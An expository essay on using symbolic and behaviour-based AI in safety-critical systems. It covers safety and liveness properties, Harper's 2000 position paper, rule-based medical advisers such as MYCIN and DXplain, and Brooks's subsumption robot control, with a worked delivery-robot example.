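# Symbolic and behaviour-based AI as foundations for safety-critical systems

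## Safety-critical systems and two ways to build an intelligent machine

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. Aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and train brakes are standard examples, and engineers have argued for decades over whether artificial intelligence (AI) has any place in such systems. Two AI traditions offer different starting points. Symbolic AI represents facts and rules explicitly and draws conclusions from them by inference or search. Behaviour-based AI builds a control system from many small modules that run at once, each linking sensing to action for one task. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000), Chris Harper, a safety engineer at the University of the West of England in Bristol, proposed using symbolic reasoning for systems that advise and diagnose,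 and behaviour-based control for machines that must respond in real time. Most AI today takes a third approach, in which a model learns from data, and anyone who wants such a model to control machinery faces the same question of what can be shown about its safety.

### What certification asks for

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) counts a wide range of systems as safety-critical, including anti-lock brakes, ventilators, chemical plant controls, emergency call systems and software that assists with medical diagnosis. A system can be safety-critical without moving anything, since a patient can die if a doctor acts on a wrong diagnosis from software.

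No safety-critical system is perfectly safe. Engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they treat a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Aviation shows how low this risk can be. According to figures the National Academies cite, someone who took a commercial jet flight every day at the 2022 level of risk would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

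A safety-critical system must pass certification before it enters service. In *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, Harper and his colleague Alan Winfield describe certification as a process of analysis, design verification and testing that must show the system will be safe within a known range of environmental conditions. The evidence and argument that justify trusting a system in a stated use are called assurance. In many industries, the developer sets them out in a structured document called the safety case.

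Much of that argument concerns hazards. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, distinguishes a mishap, which is an accident, from a hazard, which is a state that can lead to one. In air traffic control, the mishap is a mid-air collision. Whether a collision happens depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which the control system cannot influence. But the system can keep aircraft apart, so engineers define the hazard as two aircraft coming closer than a set distance and design against that.

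### Liveness and safety

Harper and Winfield distinguish liveness, the property that a system achieves its purpose, from safety, the property that it never enters a condition identified as hazardous. They hold that demonstrating either property lends no support to the other. This complicates certification, because proof that a machine does its job cannot also serve as proof that it does no harm. A parked car is safe but lacks liveness because it takes nobody anywhere, while a car that reaches every destination but knocks down a cyclist on the way has liveness without safety.

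The distinction comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property if every run that violates it contains an identifiable point after which nothing can put matters right:

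for every run σ outside P there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite continuation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α still leaves some way to succeed:

for every α there is a β such that αβ is in P.

Under these definitions, a proof of liveness gives no information about safety. A proof that a delivery machine's parcel eventually arrives does not rule out any collision, because the machine can hit somebody and still deliver the parcel afterwards. Most real requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Deliver the parcel without touching anyone" contains one of each, and each needs its own kind of proof. The usual safety proof relies on a condition that holds at the start and that every step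 preserves, while the usual liveness proof relies on a measure of the remaining work that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

A system that does nothing, like the parked car, satisfies safety requirements such as "never touch anyone", but it can violate others. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the software newsletter Computer Things, states that such a system satisfies every safety property. However, the newsletter also counts deadlines as safety properties, and an idle machine breaks a rule that it must answer within 100 milliseconds. Doing nothing also does not help a machine that has no safe state. Rushby's example is aircraft flight control, where there is no safe alternative to normal service.

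When a system does have a safe resting state, designers can make use of it. Rushby borrows an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a program checks readings from a nuclear reactor and marks any that are out of bounds as "tripped". Certain combinations of tripped readings shut the reactor down. A naive version of the program starts with every reading untripped, so if it stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous one. A safer version starts with every reading tripped and clears each one only after checking it. If this version stalls, it may shut the reactor down unnecessarily, which makes the plant unreliable but not unsafe.

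### One robot, built two ways

A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across a room at one metre per second when a person steps into its path two metres ahead and stands there. Liveness requires that the parcel reach the far side. The safety property might be that the robot never moves towards a person who is less than half a metre away. The robot then has 1.5 seconds, minus braking time, to detect the person and stop or turn.

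A sense-model-plan-act robot deals with this in a cycle. It reads its cameras and range-finders and uses the readings to build or update a world model, an internal record of its surroundings in which the walls, the destination and any obstacles appear as symbols with positions. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal, and a last stage turns those actions into motor commands. Sensor readings therefore affect the wheels only through the model and the plan. When the person steps out, the new readings add an obstacle to the model, the planner finds that it blocks the old route and plans a new one, and the wheels follow the new route.

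Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972, is the classic case of symbolic AI. It perceived its world, planned how to reach a goal and then carried out the plan. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) call this revolutionary for its time, but *Shakey the Robot* reports that the robot's ability to perceive and model its environment was limited. An expert system, a program that advises people such as doctors or engineers, has a similar structure. As Harper describes it, the user supplies the facts, a knowledge base holds the rules of the field, and an inference engine draws the conclusions.

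A behaviour-based robot has no central model or plan. One behaviour module steers towards the far side of the room, while another reads the range-finder and commands a stop whenever something is close. Both run all the time. When the person steps out, the stopping module sends its command on the next pass of its own short loop, while the steering module keeps commanding forward motion. The robot therefore needs arbitration, a rule that determines which module controls an actuator when several send commands. In this robot, the stop command takes priority. When the person walks on, the stop commands end and the steering module controls the wheels again.

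Designers have tried several forms of arbitration. Harper and Winfield list fixed priorities, vector addition of commands, and signals by which modules excite or inhibit one another. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture uses fixed priorities, with higher layers overriding lower ones when necessary.

The two designs divide the work differently. A sense-model-plan-act robot has one component for each kind of processing, and every task passes through all of them, whereas a behaviour-based robot has one component for each task, and each component handles everything from sensor to motor. Either robot can act unsafely or fail to complete its task. A planner with an out-of-date model may drive into the person, or may keep revising its plan and never set off. A robot with only the two modules above may wait all afternoon in front of someone who does not move, which is safe but leaves its task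 undone.

A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions that a machine acquires through training rather than from hand-written code. The delivery robot's policy could be a neural network, trained on many recorded or simulated crossings, that converts camera images into wheel speeds.

### The York mailing list, autumn 2000

The University of York ran an e-mail list where people who work on safety-critical systems discussed aircraft, trains and nuclear power stations. EEJournal's *Safety and Aristotle* (2009) gives an outsider's impression that many members were thoughtful but that the group could not agree on some fundamental things.

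Ken Frith began a discussion of intelligent systems that ran from about 29 September to 2 October 2000. His clients wanted to use machine intelligence, from knowledge-based systems to neural networks, in safety-related products. He usually told them not to, at least for safety-critical functions, but was finding this harder to enforce. He wrote that the idea of applying formal proofs to such systems "leaves me cold". He could not see how anyone would assure a system that changes itself as it learns, since a test applies only to the version tested.

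In a reply to Frith that Harper quotes, Peter Ladkin wrote that nobody had a method for checking a system's "intelligence" that came close to verification in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying a system and proving that a design meets the specification. In another reply, Mike Ellims argued that embedded software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world, so the analysis has to cover the effects of software errors on the whole system.

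Leveson described riding in a car at a demonstration of an American automated highway project. On a straight stretch of road closed to other traffic, the car suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that the vision system had been confused by a shadow perhaps four inches wide. Leveson also sat on the committee that later recommended ending the programme. Harper suspected that the car's world model had failed to keep up with a rapid change in the image, but he did not know how the car's software was organised, and in a footnote to his paper he invited Leveson or others to supply the details.

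### Harper's division of labour

Harper wrote a long reply, which his web page lists as a position paper intended to promote further debate. He was then a part-time research student working on a doctorate about how to design behaviour-based systems for safety-critical uses, so he had a stake in one side of the argument. The reply starts from the premise that formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but cannot by themselves show that the specified behaviour is right in the world. Harper argued that engineers need a theory of intelligent behaviour to show this, and that AI offered two, which he called "Classic" and "Modern".

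He assigned classic AI, which is symbolic reasoning, to medical diagnosis, hazard advice and similar work. These tasks involve handling knowledge, which people do at least partly by reasoning with symbols. He also saw an advantage for safety, because a symbolic system can represent "risk" or "safety" explicitly in its knowledge and inferences, which gives an assessor a chance of finding out why it reached an unsafe decision. Still, he said only that such methods "may be acceptable" where the system has a secondary, advisory role.

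Harper preferred the behaviour-based approach, which he called Modern AI, for machinery. Most safety-critical systems are critical because they control equipment that can hurt people, and this equipment may have to respond in real time to avoid an accident. Harper held that symbolic robots had a poor record in changing surroundings and that behaviour-based robots had done better. He advised people with current projects to define the system as a hierarchy of modules, with one module for each task. This should, "hopefully", give more dependable results and make the system easier to analyse for safety, at least qualitatively. The mathematics to support this hope was still emerging, and he thought proofs of stability were the most promising route to it.

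On this view, the delivery robot should cross the room under behaviour-based control, while a program that advises the building's manager on where robots may safely operate could reason with symbols. The proposal rests on three empirical claims. The first is that a machine that acts through a world model will tend to act too late when its surroundings change quickly. The second is that a collection of task modules is easier to analyse, even though the behaviour of the whole emerges from their interactions. The third, on which the symbolic half depends, is that explicit rules can still be inspected in a system large enough to be useful.

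### What he advised for products of the day

Harper said these ideas were for research only, meant for applications ten years or more from service and for prototypes kept well away from the public. He cautioned that trials of self-driving cars on public roads needed very careful thought.

In October 2000 he repeated three steps for engineers who had to build AI into a system, which he credited to Frith, Neil Hudson, Ellims and Ladkin. They should first try to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI or put interlocks around it, using AI-free components and a conventional hazard analysis. An interlock is a mechanism that makes one event depend on another; Rushby's example is a switch that breaks the circuit when someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment. If no reasonable interlock was possible, they should withdraw from the project.

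For the delivery robot, the first step might mean replacing it with a conveyor belt behind a rail. The second might mean wiring a pressure-sensitive bumper directly to the motor supply, so that contact cuts the power whatever the software commands. Ladkin offered a professional justification for the third. He interpreted the British Computer Society's code of practice as allowing engineers to refuse a contract for something impossible and requiring them to state that it is impossible. A customer who could find no safety analyst willing to take the job would have to abandon the project or face jail.

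Harper expected industrial projects to wait "perhaps as much as 10 years" for behaviour-based methods. Industry was similarly cautious about neural networks. Kurd and Kelly reported in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) that these networks typically had an advisory role in safety-critical applications, if they were used at all. Industry was thus already separating AI that advises from AI that controls, but for a different reason from Harper's. It gave neural networks advisory roles because nobody had an analytical method for certifying them.

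His paper later reached readers outside safety engineering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, cited it in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) as further reading on formal methods for AI safety, although much of the paper is about what those methods leave out. Safety standards have changed slowly since. The National Academies reported in 2025 that many current standards do not directly address machine learning, and that some explicitly forbid certain uses of it.

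## The case for symbolic reasoning

Harper wanted engineers to have a theory of intelligent behaviour before they trusted machines to show it, and the symbolic tradition had offered one since the 1970s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward the physical symbol system hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. A physical symbol system holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger expressions. It also runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process the system can carry out. An ordinary computer running a program meets all these conditions.

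The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented this as a claim that evidence could overturn. They cited working AI programs as evidence for sufficiency and psychological studies of human problem-solving as evidence for necessity. They also proposed that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying expressions until one passes the test for a solution.

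To use symbolic reasoning, a safety engineer needs only to assume that people can write down the expertise of one field as symbolic expressions, and that a program can reach expert conclusions by manipulating them. Where that assumption holds, the machine stores the knowledge behind each decision in a form that a person can read. A program that advises on drug doses does not have to be generally intelligent, and it would work just as well if the human brain turned out not to be a symbol system.

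### How a rule-based adviser works

The best-known symbolic advisers are rule-based systems, which store knowledge as rules of the form "if these premises hold, then draw this conclusion". Take a hospital program that recommends antibiotics for cancer patients. Its facts about one patient are that he weighs 70 kg, has a serious infection with gram-negative bacteria (one of the two broad classes of bacteria) and received cisplatin yesterday. Cisplatin is a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. The program also stores facts about antibiotics: gentamicin and ceftazidime both act against these bacteria, and gentamicin can damage the kidneys. Three rules, much simpler than real prescribing, are enough to show the method:

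- **Rule 1.** If the patient has a serious gram-negative infection, then gentamicin is a candidate.
- **Rule 2.** If gentamicin is a candidate, then propose 5 mg a day for each kilogram of body weight.
- **Hazard rule.** If a proposed drug can damage an organ that the patient's essential treatment already puts at risk, and an alternative drug lacks this effect, then withhold the proposed drug and suggest the alternative.

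The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules' premises with the known facts, adds any conclusion that follows and repeats. Rule 1 matches the patient's infection and makes gentamicin a candidate. That conclusion satisfies rule 2, which gives a dose of 5 × 70 = 350 mg a day. All the premises of the hazard rule now hold, because cisplatin has put the kidneys at risk, gentamicin could harm them further and ceftazidime is available. The engine withholds the gentamicin and suggests ceftazidime.

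Reasoning from data to conclusions in this way is forward chaining. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, relied mainly on backward chaining. A backward-chaining engine starts from a question, such as which drug to give, and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. It then treats the premises of those rules as new questions, and prompts the doctor for an answer when no rule can supply one.

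The engine can record which rules it applied to which facts, and this record explains its conclusions. If the doctor asks how the program arrived at ceftazidime, it can display the hazard rule and the facts that satisfied it. The record is just as useful after an accident. Suppose the program had recommended gentamicin and the patient's kidneys had failed. An investigator could find out whether a nurse had forgotten to enter the cisplatin, the drug data lacked gentamicin's effect on the kidneys, or somebody had written the hazard rule wrongly, faults that each need a different remedy.

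MYCIN worked on the same principles at a larger scale. *Details of the Consultation System* reports that the original version had 200 rules, and a rule could attach a degree of confidence to its conclusion. The program could also display its rules in English. Rule 209, which *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making* reproduces, first checks that the culture came from the blood, that the organism is associated with significant disease and that it entered through the gut.

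A record of rules can omit the reasons for them, as William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. MYCIN's rules link data to hypotheses, but the program does not contain the models of disease that justify those links. A rule that withholds the antibiotic tetracycline from children, for example, does not include the reason they should not take it. A doctor who reads the rule can see what the program did, but has to look elsewhere to judge whether the rule is right or when to make an exception.

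### Making safety part of the knowledge

John Fox, a cognitive scientist who worked with Newell and Simon before moving into medical AI in Britain, believed that a system could be safe only if people could recover the reasons for its decisions. In *Safe expert systems* (1990), he described growing concern about catastrophic errors by expert systems and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He argued that a supervisor or auditor must be able to examine the options a system considered, the data and assumptions it used, and the goal of the decision.

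Fox and the computer scientist Subrata Das developed this approach in *Safe and Sound*, a book published a few months before Harper's paper, with a foreword by Simon. They worked at a cancer research institute, and Fox explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) that they chose logic programming because their software would affect real patients and they wanted some guarantee of its quality. Their distinctive proposal was to represent safety and risk as knowledge that the system itself reasons about. Engineers normally analyse hazards before they build a system and then design them out, so the finished program may contain no reference to them. A program that holds general knowledge about hazards can also check combinations of treatments that its designers never listed.

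Das had already worked on rules of this kind with Hammond, Harris and colleagues, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, published in 1994. The team studied protocols, the detailed treatment plans for cancer trials. A clinic might use as many as 40 of these, each 30 to 50 pages long. From the protocols and from discussions with clinical and pharmacy staff, the team extracted general safety rules. One of them forbids action A during action B when four conditions hold:

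1. B is a necessary part of the plan.
2. B produces an effect that may be hazardous.
3. A makes this effect worse or more likely.
4. A has an alternative without the effect.

With cisplatin as B and gentamicin as A, this becomes the hazard rule in the example above, a pairing Hammond and colleagues used themselves. But the general rule does not mention drugs, and they suggested that other fields could reuse it. They wrote similar rules for other dangers. One recommends a protective step when a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting. Another produces a warning when careless execution would be dangerous, as with a drug that can cause seizures unless staff infuse it slowly.

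Their program, OaSiS, recommended a treatment and let the doctor change it. The team used some of the safety rules as integrity constraints, which are conditions that every update to the database of treatment decisions must satisfy. These rules therefore applied to the doctor's changes as well as to the program's recommendations.

Simple if-then rules could not express everything in the protocols, such as the order of events or the difference between what a doctor may do and what a doctor must do. The team experimented with a modal logic, which has operators that qualify a statement. For example, [RECO]a means that action a can be recommended, [SAFE]a that it is safe and [AUTH]a that it is authorised. Other operators express preference, obligation and the interval during which something is true. Because these judgements are separate, someone investigating a harmful treatment can tell from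 the record whether the program wrongly concluded that it was safe, or correctly concluded that it was unsafe and somebody authorised it anyway. Such rules also partly answer Clancey's criticism, because they include the effect that makes an action dangerous.

Such a system still cannot reason about a hazard that nobody has described to it. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, accepted that a program working as intended can give bad clinical advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions. They also held that nobody can prove a body of medical knowledge complete or objectively correct, since it only reflects current professional and scientific opinion. They therefore recommended further measures, including a hazard analysis at the start of development, a time-stamped record of operations, a safety case and "guardian" functions that intervene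 when nobody has acted on a hazard.

Few suppliers adopted these ideas. Fox told Luke Muehlhauser, in *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), that he had naïvely expected AI developers to accept a duty of care like that of drug companies. He said that developers of commercial tools had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and that safety took "a back seat".

### MYCIN against the specialists

The classic evidence that written rules can match expert judgement comes from *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. The task, as their later account *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains, was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism responsible. Nine people, ranging from students to faculty members, prescribed for the same cases, and eight specialists judged all the prescriptions without knowing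 which came from the computer. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, explains that this blinding is valuable because experts who know they are assessing a computer may judge it by their opinions of computers.

The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of cases, and none of the human prescribers scored above 62.5%. If all eight specialists judged all ten cases, they made 80 judgements of each prescriber, and MYCIN received only two more acceptable ratings than the best human, 52 against 50. The trial supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the best of these doctors on this task. It also shows how little agreement there was about the right answer, as the panel rejected even the best prescribers' choices more than a third of the time.

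Rushby included psychologists' finding that very simple equations often predict better than expert judges, which complicates the comparison with experts. In one experiment on students' grades at the University of Oregon, the judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave 0.60, and even random weights gave 0.51. Matching experts may therefore take much less than a large set of rules. An argument for symbolic systems in safety-critical work has to rest on more than accuracy, and the strongest additional reason is that people can examine how the system reached its answer.

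MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, and its result is now of historical interest. But it prompted an objection that applies to every specialised adviser.

### The patient with the ruptured aorta

Brooks, the designer of the subsumption architecture, observed that if a doctor gave MYCIN the case of a patient bleeding heavily from a ruptured aorta, the program would look for a bacterial cause. MYCIN had rules about infections but no model of a human body or of what can happen to one. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a champion of logic, had similarly written in a 1985 note, *Bacteriology as an example AI knowledge representation problem*, that the expert systems of the time provided only for certain kinds of knowledge and certain ways of using it.

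Brooks took the example to show that people were doing the hard part. A doctor looks at a sick person, decides that the problem is an infection and describes it in the program's vocabulary before the program starts. The example is also worrying for safety, because the mistake would not show up in the record of MYCIN's reasoning. Each rule it applied might be correct for a patient who did have an infection.

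Rushby's report for NASA is not about Brooks, but it supports the reply that engineers can hold a system to a stated range of competence. Rushby divided the requirements for AI software into two groups. Service requirements cover matters such as input formats, speed and explanation facilities, and engineers can state them as precisely as they would for any other software. Competency requirements concern the knowledge or skill the system should show, and these may have to remain vague. He divided competency requirements into a desired level, which describes how well the system should perform, usually by comparison with human experts, and a minimum level, which limits how badly it may perform. Rushby noted that minimum requirements can have much in common with safety specifications.

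His example was a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could say exactly what the best loading plan was, or check that a given plan was the best. But when a crew drops heavy equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced at every stage as the load moves and leaves. A separate, much simpler program can test any plan against this precise minimum requirement by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage.

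For MYCIN, the desired level would be to prescribe as well as specialists do. One minimum requirement might be that it never recommends a drug that has previously caused the patient a serious reaction, which a simple program could check against the patient's notes. Brooks's case needs a different requirement, that MYCIN must decline any patient whose main problem is not an infection. This is much harder to check because it requires some knowledge of everything else that can go wrong with a person.

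In a hospital, the doctor can enforce this limit by deciding when to consult the program. Fox and Thomson proposed restricting some systems to qualified users, and one of their four risk levels covers programs whose advice is harmless in itself but which may neglect another condition that needs treatment. The reply to Brooks therefore works for a program that advises a competent user, but it is much weaker for a machine that acts alone, because nobody is there to stop it from treating a patient outside its expertise. This supports Harper's restriction of symbolic systems to a secondary, advisory role.

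Rushby did not think the expert systems of his day were close to meeting such requirements. Most had no specification, so their users might not recognise a failure. Developers often built them by continual tinkering. When several rules applied at once, a small change in the input could alter which one the engine ran and produce a very different answer. Some engines were also logically unsound. For example, the standard interpreters for Prolog, a logic programming language, left out a check needed for soundness to save time. A system with readable rules can still be unpredictable, and formally verifying its rule base is a separate task.

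### Trials of PROforma

*Safe and Sound* also presented PROforma, a language for describing clinical decisions and processes so that a computer can carry them out. A PROforma program sets out the arguments for and against each option, which a doctor can read before deciding. *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reviewed eight trials with quantitative results and reported significant benefits in all of them.

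One program, LISA, advised on drug doses for children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Clinicians departed from the treatment protocol on 37% of occasions without it and never with it. The trial used past cases, and Fox and colleagues called it indicative rather than definitive. Another program supported the assessment of women with suspected breast cancer, which involves four linked decisions. Twenty-four breast clinicians working through paper cases made 16 potentially critical errors without the program and one with it.

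Fox and colleagues considered the trial of Retrogram the most definitive. This program interprets genetic test results and advises on drugs for people with HIV. The trial, run at several centres, measured the amount of virus in patients' blood. Genetic information alone improved the results, but many more patients reached the target level when doctors also had the program's interpretation and advice.

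Fox and colleagues argued that small improvements in consistency matter because errors accumulate. They counted about 65 decisions in the full course of breast cancer care where a mistake could seriously affect a patient. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance that a patient receives error-free care is 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52%. With a 5% chance of error, it falls to 0.95⁶⁵, or less than 4%.

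These trials are encouraging, but the people who developed the language wrote the review. They calculated that the probability of all eight results being positive by chance was 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. That figure assumes that the trials were independent and that no unsuccessful ones went unreported. The leukaemia and breast cancer trials measured how closely clinicians followed the programs' own guidance. Better compliance helps patients only if the guidance is right for them, which is why the HIV trial is stronger evidence.

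Fox and colleagues cite a review of 100 trials of decision support that covered many techniques besides PROforma and found more modest results. Practitioners performed better in 62 of the 97 studies that measured their performance, including 19 of 29 on drug dosing but only 4 of 10 on diagnosis.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance. The breast cancer trial shows that the program reduced errors on the cases in the experiment, but a safety case would also need an argument about cases outside the experiment.

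### DXplain against language models

Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing DXplain, a large symbolic system for medical diagnosis, since the 1980s. Its knowledge base contains more than 2,680 disease profiles, over 6,100 clinical findings and hundreds of thousands of data points that link them. A doctor enters findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program returns a ranked list of diagnoses with the evidence for each.

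Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain, which their own laboratory makes, with two large language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could tell, none of the cases had been on the internet, so the language models' training data was unlikely to include them. They counted a system as successful on a case if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in its first 25 suggestions.

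| Information supplied | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, with laboratory results | 26 of 36 (72%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| All findings, without laboratory results | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. DXplain also depended on doctors to read each case and mark the findings, and on two of the researchers to translate these into its vocabulary, whereas the language models received the text as written. Brooks complained about this kind of division of labour. In preliminary work, however, Feldman and colleagues found that a language model could reliably extract findings from a case description and convert them for DXplain.

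The researchers ran the language models in March 2024, using versions that are now far out of date. *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (Fierce Healthcare, April 2026) describes a later study that tested 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standardised cases during 2025 and found that they often handled diagnosis poorly. That study does not show how DXplain would compare with the best current models. The 2025 comparison is better evidence that a symbolic system could still compete with the language models of early 2024 than that it would outperform today's models.

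DXplain's failures are more informative for safety than its score. It missed nine diagnoses in every version of the test, and the researchers could explain why. Some patients had a rare disease and only vague symptoms such as fever and chills, which led the program to favour common illnesses. In other cases, the fault lay in knowledge-base entries, which an editor can find and correct. The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, lacked a relevant laboratory finding. DXplain also missed a tear in the wall of the aorta because it gave too much weight to the patient's three weeks of chest pain as evidence against that diagnosis.

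Yet the researchers found the faults by working backwards from the known diagnosis. The errors had survived in a knowledge base that specialists had maintained for decades. DXplain therefore supports Fox's claim that people can trace a symbolic system's bad decision to its cause, even in a very large system. It gives much less support to the hope that people can find such faults by inspection before they lead to a bad decision.

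## The case for behaviour-based control

Harper preferred behaviour-based control for machines that act with nobody to check them. He was thinking mainly of the subsumption architecture, which Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986).

Brooks wanted a robot that could pursue several goals at once, cope with sensors that give conflicting readings, keep working when parts fail and gain new abilities without slowing down. One of his examples is a robot inspecting railway track when a train approaches. Getting off the track now matters more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance.

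### Layers of competence

Brooks defined eight levels of competence, each an informal description of how a robot should behave in any surroundings it meets. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, moving or stationary. At level 1 it also wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it also maps its surroundings and plans routes. At level 7, the highest, it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly.

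The engineer first builds a complete control system for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The next layer can read data from the first and inject data into it, and the two together achieve level 1. The robot works as soon as it has one layer, whereas a sense-model-plan-act robot cannot run until all its stages are built.

The upper levels include maps and plans, which Brooks did not yet oppose; he called map making crucially important. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the 1986 paper presents subsumption as compatible with the usual design, although the layers Brooks built looked quite different. Brooks had completed levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

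### Small machines joined by wires

Each layer is a network of modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and follows rules for moving between them. Brooks never needed more than sixteen states for a module. The modules run at their own pace, share no memory and communicate only by sending messages along "wires".

Level 0 has six modules. Sonar turns the echoes from a ring of twelve range sensors into a rough map of obstacles around the robot. Collide sends a halt signal if anything is dead ahead. Feelforce treats each detected object as a source of repulsive force and adds up the forces. Runaway commands a move when the total becomes significant. Turn and Forward operate the motors.

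At level 1, a module called Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid bends that heading around obstacles. Avoid waits until it has received both a heading and a force, then adds them:

F = h − Σᵢ (k / dᵢ²) uᵢ

Here h is the desired heading expressed as a pull, dᵢ is the distance to object i, uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing towards it, and k sets the strength of the repulsion. An object one metre away pushes four times as hard as an object two metres away. Avoid ignores the resulting movement and waits again if it would take less than a second. Otherwise, Avoid sends a command to the motors.

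A module in a higher layer can suppress an input in a lower layer, replacing the usual messages with its own for a set time. It can also inhibit an output, which blocks the messages without replacing them. The Avoid module uses suppression to replace the Runaway module's commands with its own.

This arrangement gives the robot a fallback. If a higher layer sends no commands in time, its suppression lapses and the lower layer's commands reach the motors again. But the fallback works only if the higher layer stops sending commands, because a faulty layer that keeps sending bad ones will keep overriding a working layer below it.

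Messages can also get lost, which Brooks said happens quite often. Each input holds only the latest message, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. He could accept this because modules keep sending fresh messages, so a lost heading has little effect on the robot. A safety engineer would need to know how many halt signals in a row could go missing.

### Connell's colony

Jonathan Connell, who worked with Brooks, simplified the scheme into a "colony-style" architecture in *Minimalist Mobile Robotics* (1990). Harper explains that Brooks's layers still passed information through several modules in sequence, and that some modules kept a few symbolic representations. Connell removed nearly all of this. His modules connect sensors to commands almost by reflex and affect one another only where their outputs compete for an actuator.

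A module in the colony sends a command only when something needs correcting. It needs a condition that determines when it applies and a rule that determines which command it sends. When the condition is false, the module sends nothing and a lower-priority command takes effect, so the robot needs no central scheduler to choose between modules.

Having modules send signals only when they have something to correct is a drawback for safety, because a broken module that sends nothing looks exactly like a working module with nothing to correct. An engineer would have to add a regular test to tell them apart.

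### A detour, step by step

The delivery robot described earlier could wait indefinitely in front of a person who did not move. Adding a third module, a detour module in Connell's style, solves this. The steering module sends "straight across the room" every tenth of a second. The detour module sends "45 degrees left" when something is within 1.5 metres and no more than 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Its command suppresses the steering module's for one second. The stopping module has a separate wire to the motors and halts the robot if anything is dead ahead within 0.8 metres.

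The robot is moving at one metre per second when somebody steps out two metres in front of it and stands still. If it can turn instantly, events run as follows:

| Time | Distance to person | Steering module | Detour module | Course of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 2.0 m | sends "straight" | sends nothing | straight |
| 0.4 s | 1.6 m | sends "straight" | sends nothing | straight |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m | sends "straight", blocked | sends "left" | diagonally left |
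| 1.0 s | 1.2 m | sends "straight", blocked | sends nothing | diagonally left |
| 1.5 s | 1.1 m | sends "straight" | sends nothing | straight |
| 2.3 s | 0.7 m | sends "straight" | sends nothing | straight, passing the person |

After the turn, the person is no longer ahead of the robot, so the detour module stops sending commands. It continues to suppress the steering module until the 1.5-second mark, by which time the robot has moved 0.7 metres to the side. The steering module then regains control of the wheels, and the robot passes the person without coming within half a metre of them.

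This path results from the person's position, a switch and two simple rules; no module planned it. It depends heavily on the one-second setting. With a half-second setting, the robot would have moved only 0.35 metres sideways when it straightened up. The person would still be roughly ahead, and the detour module would have to start again.

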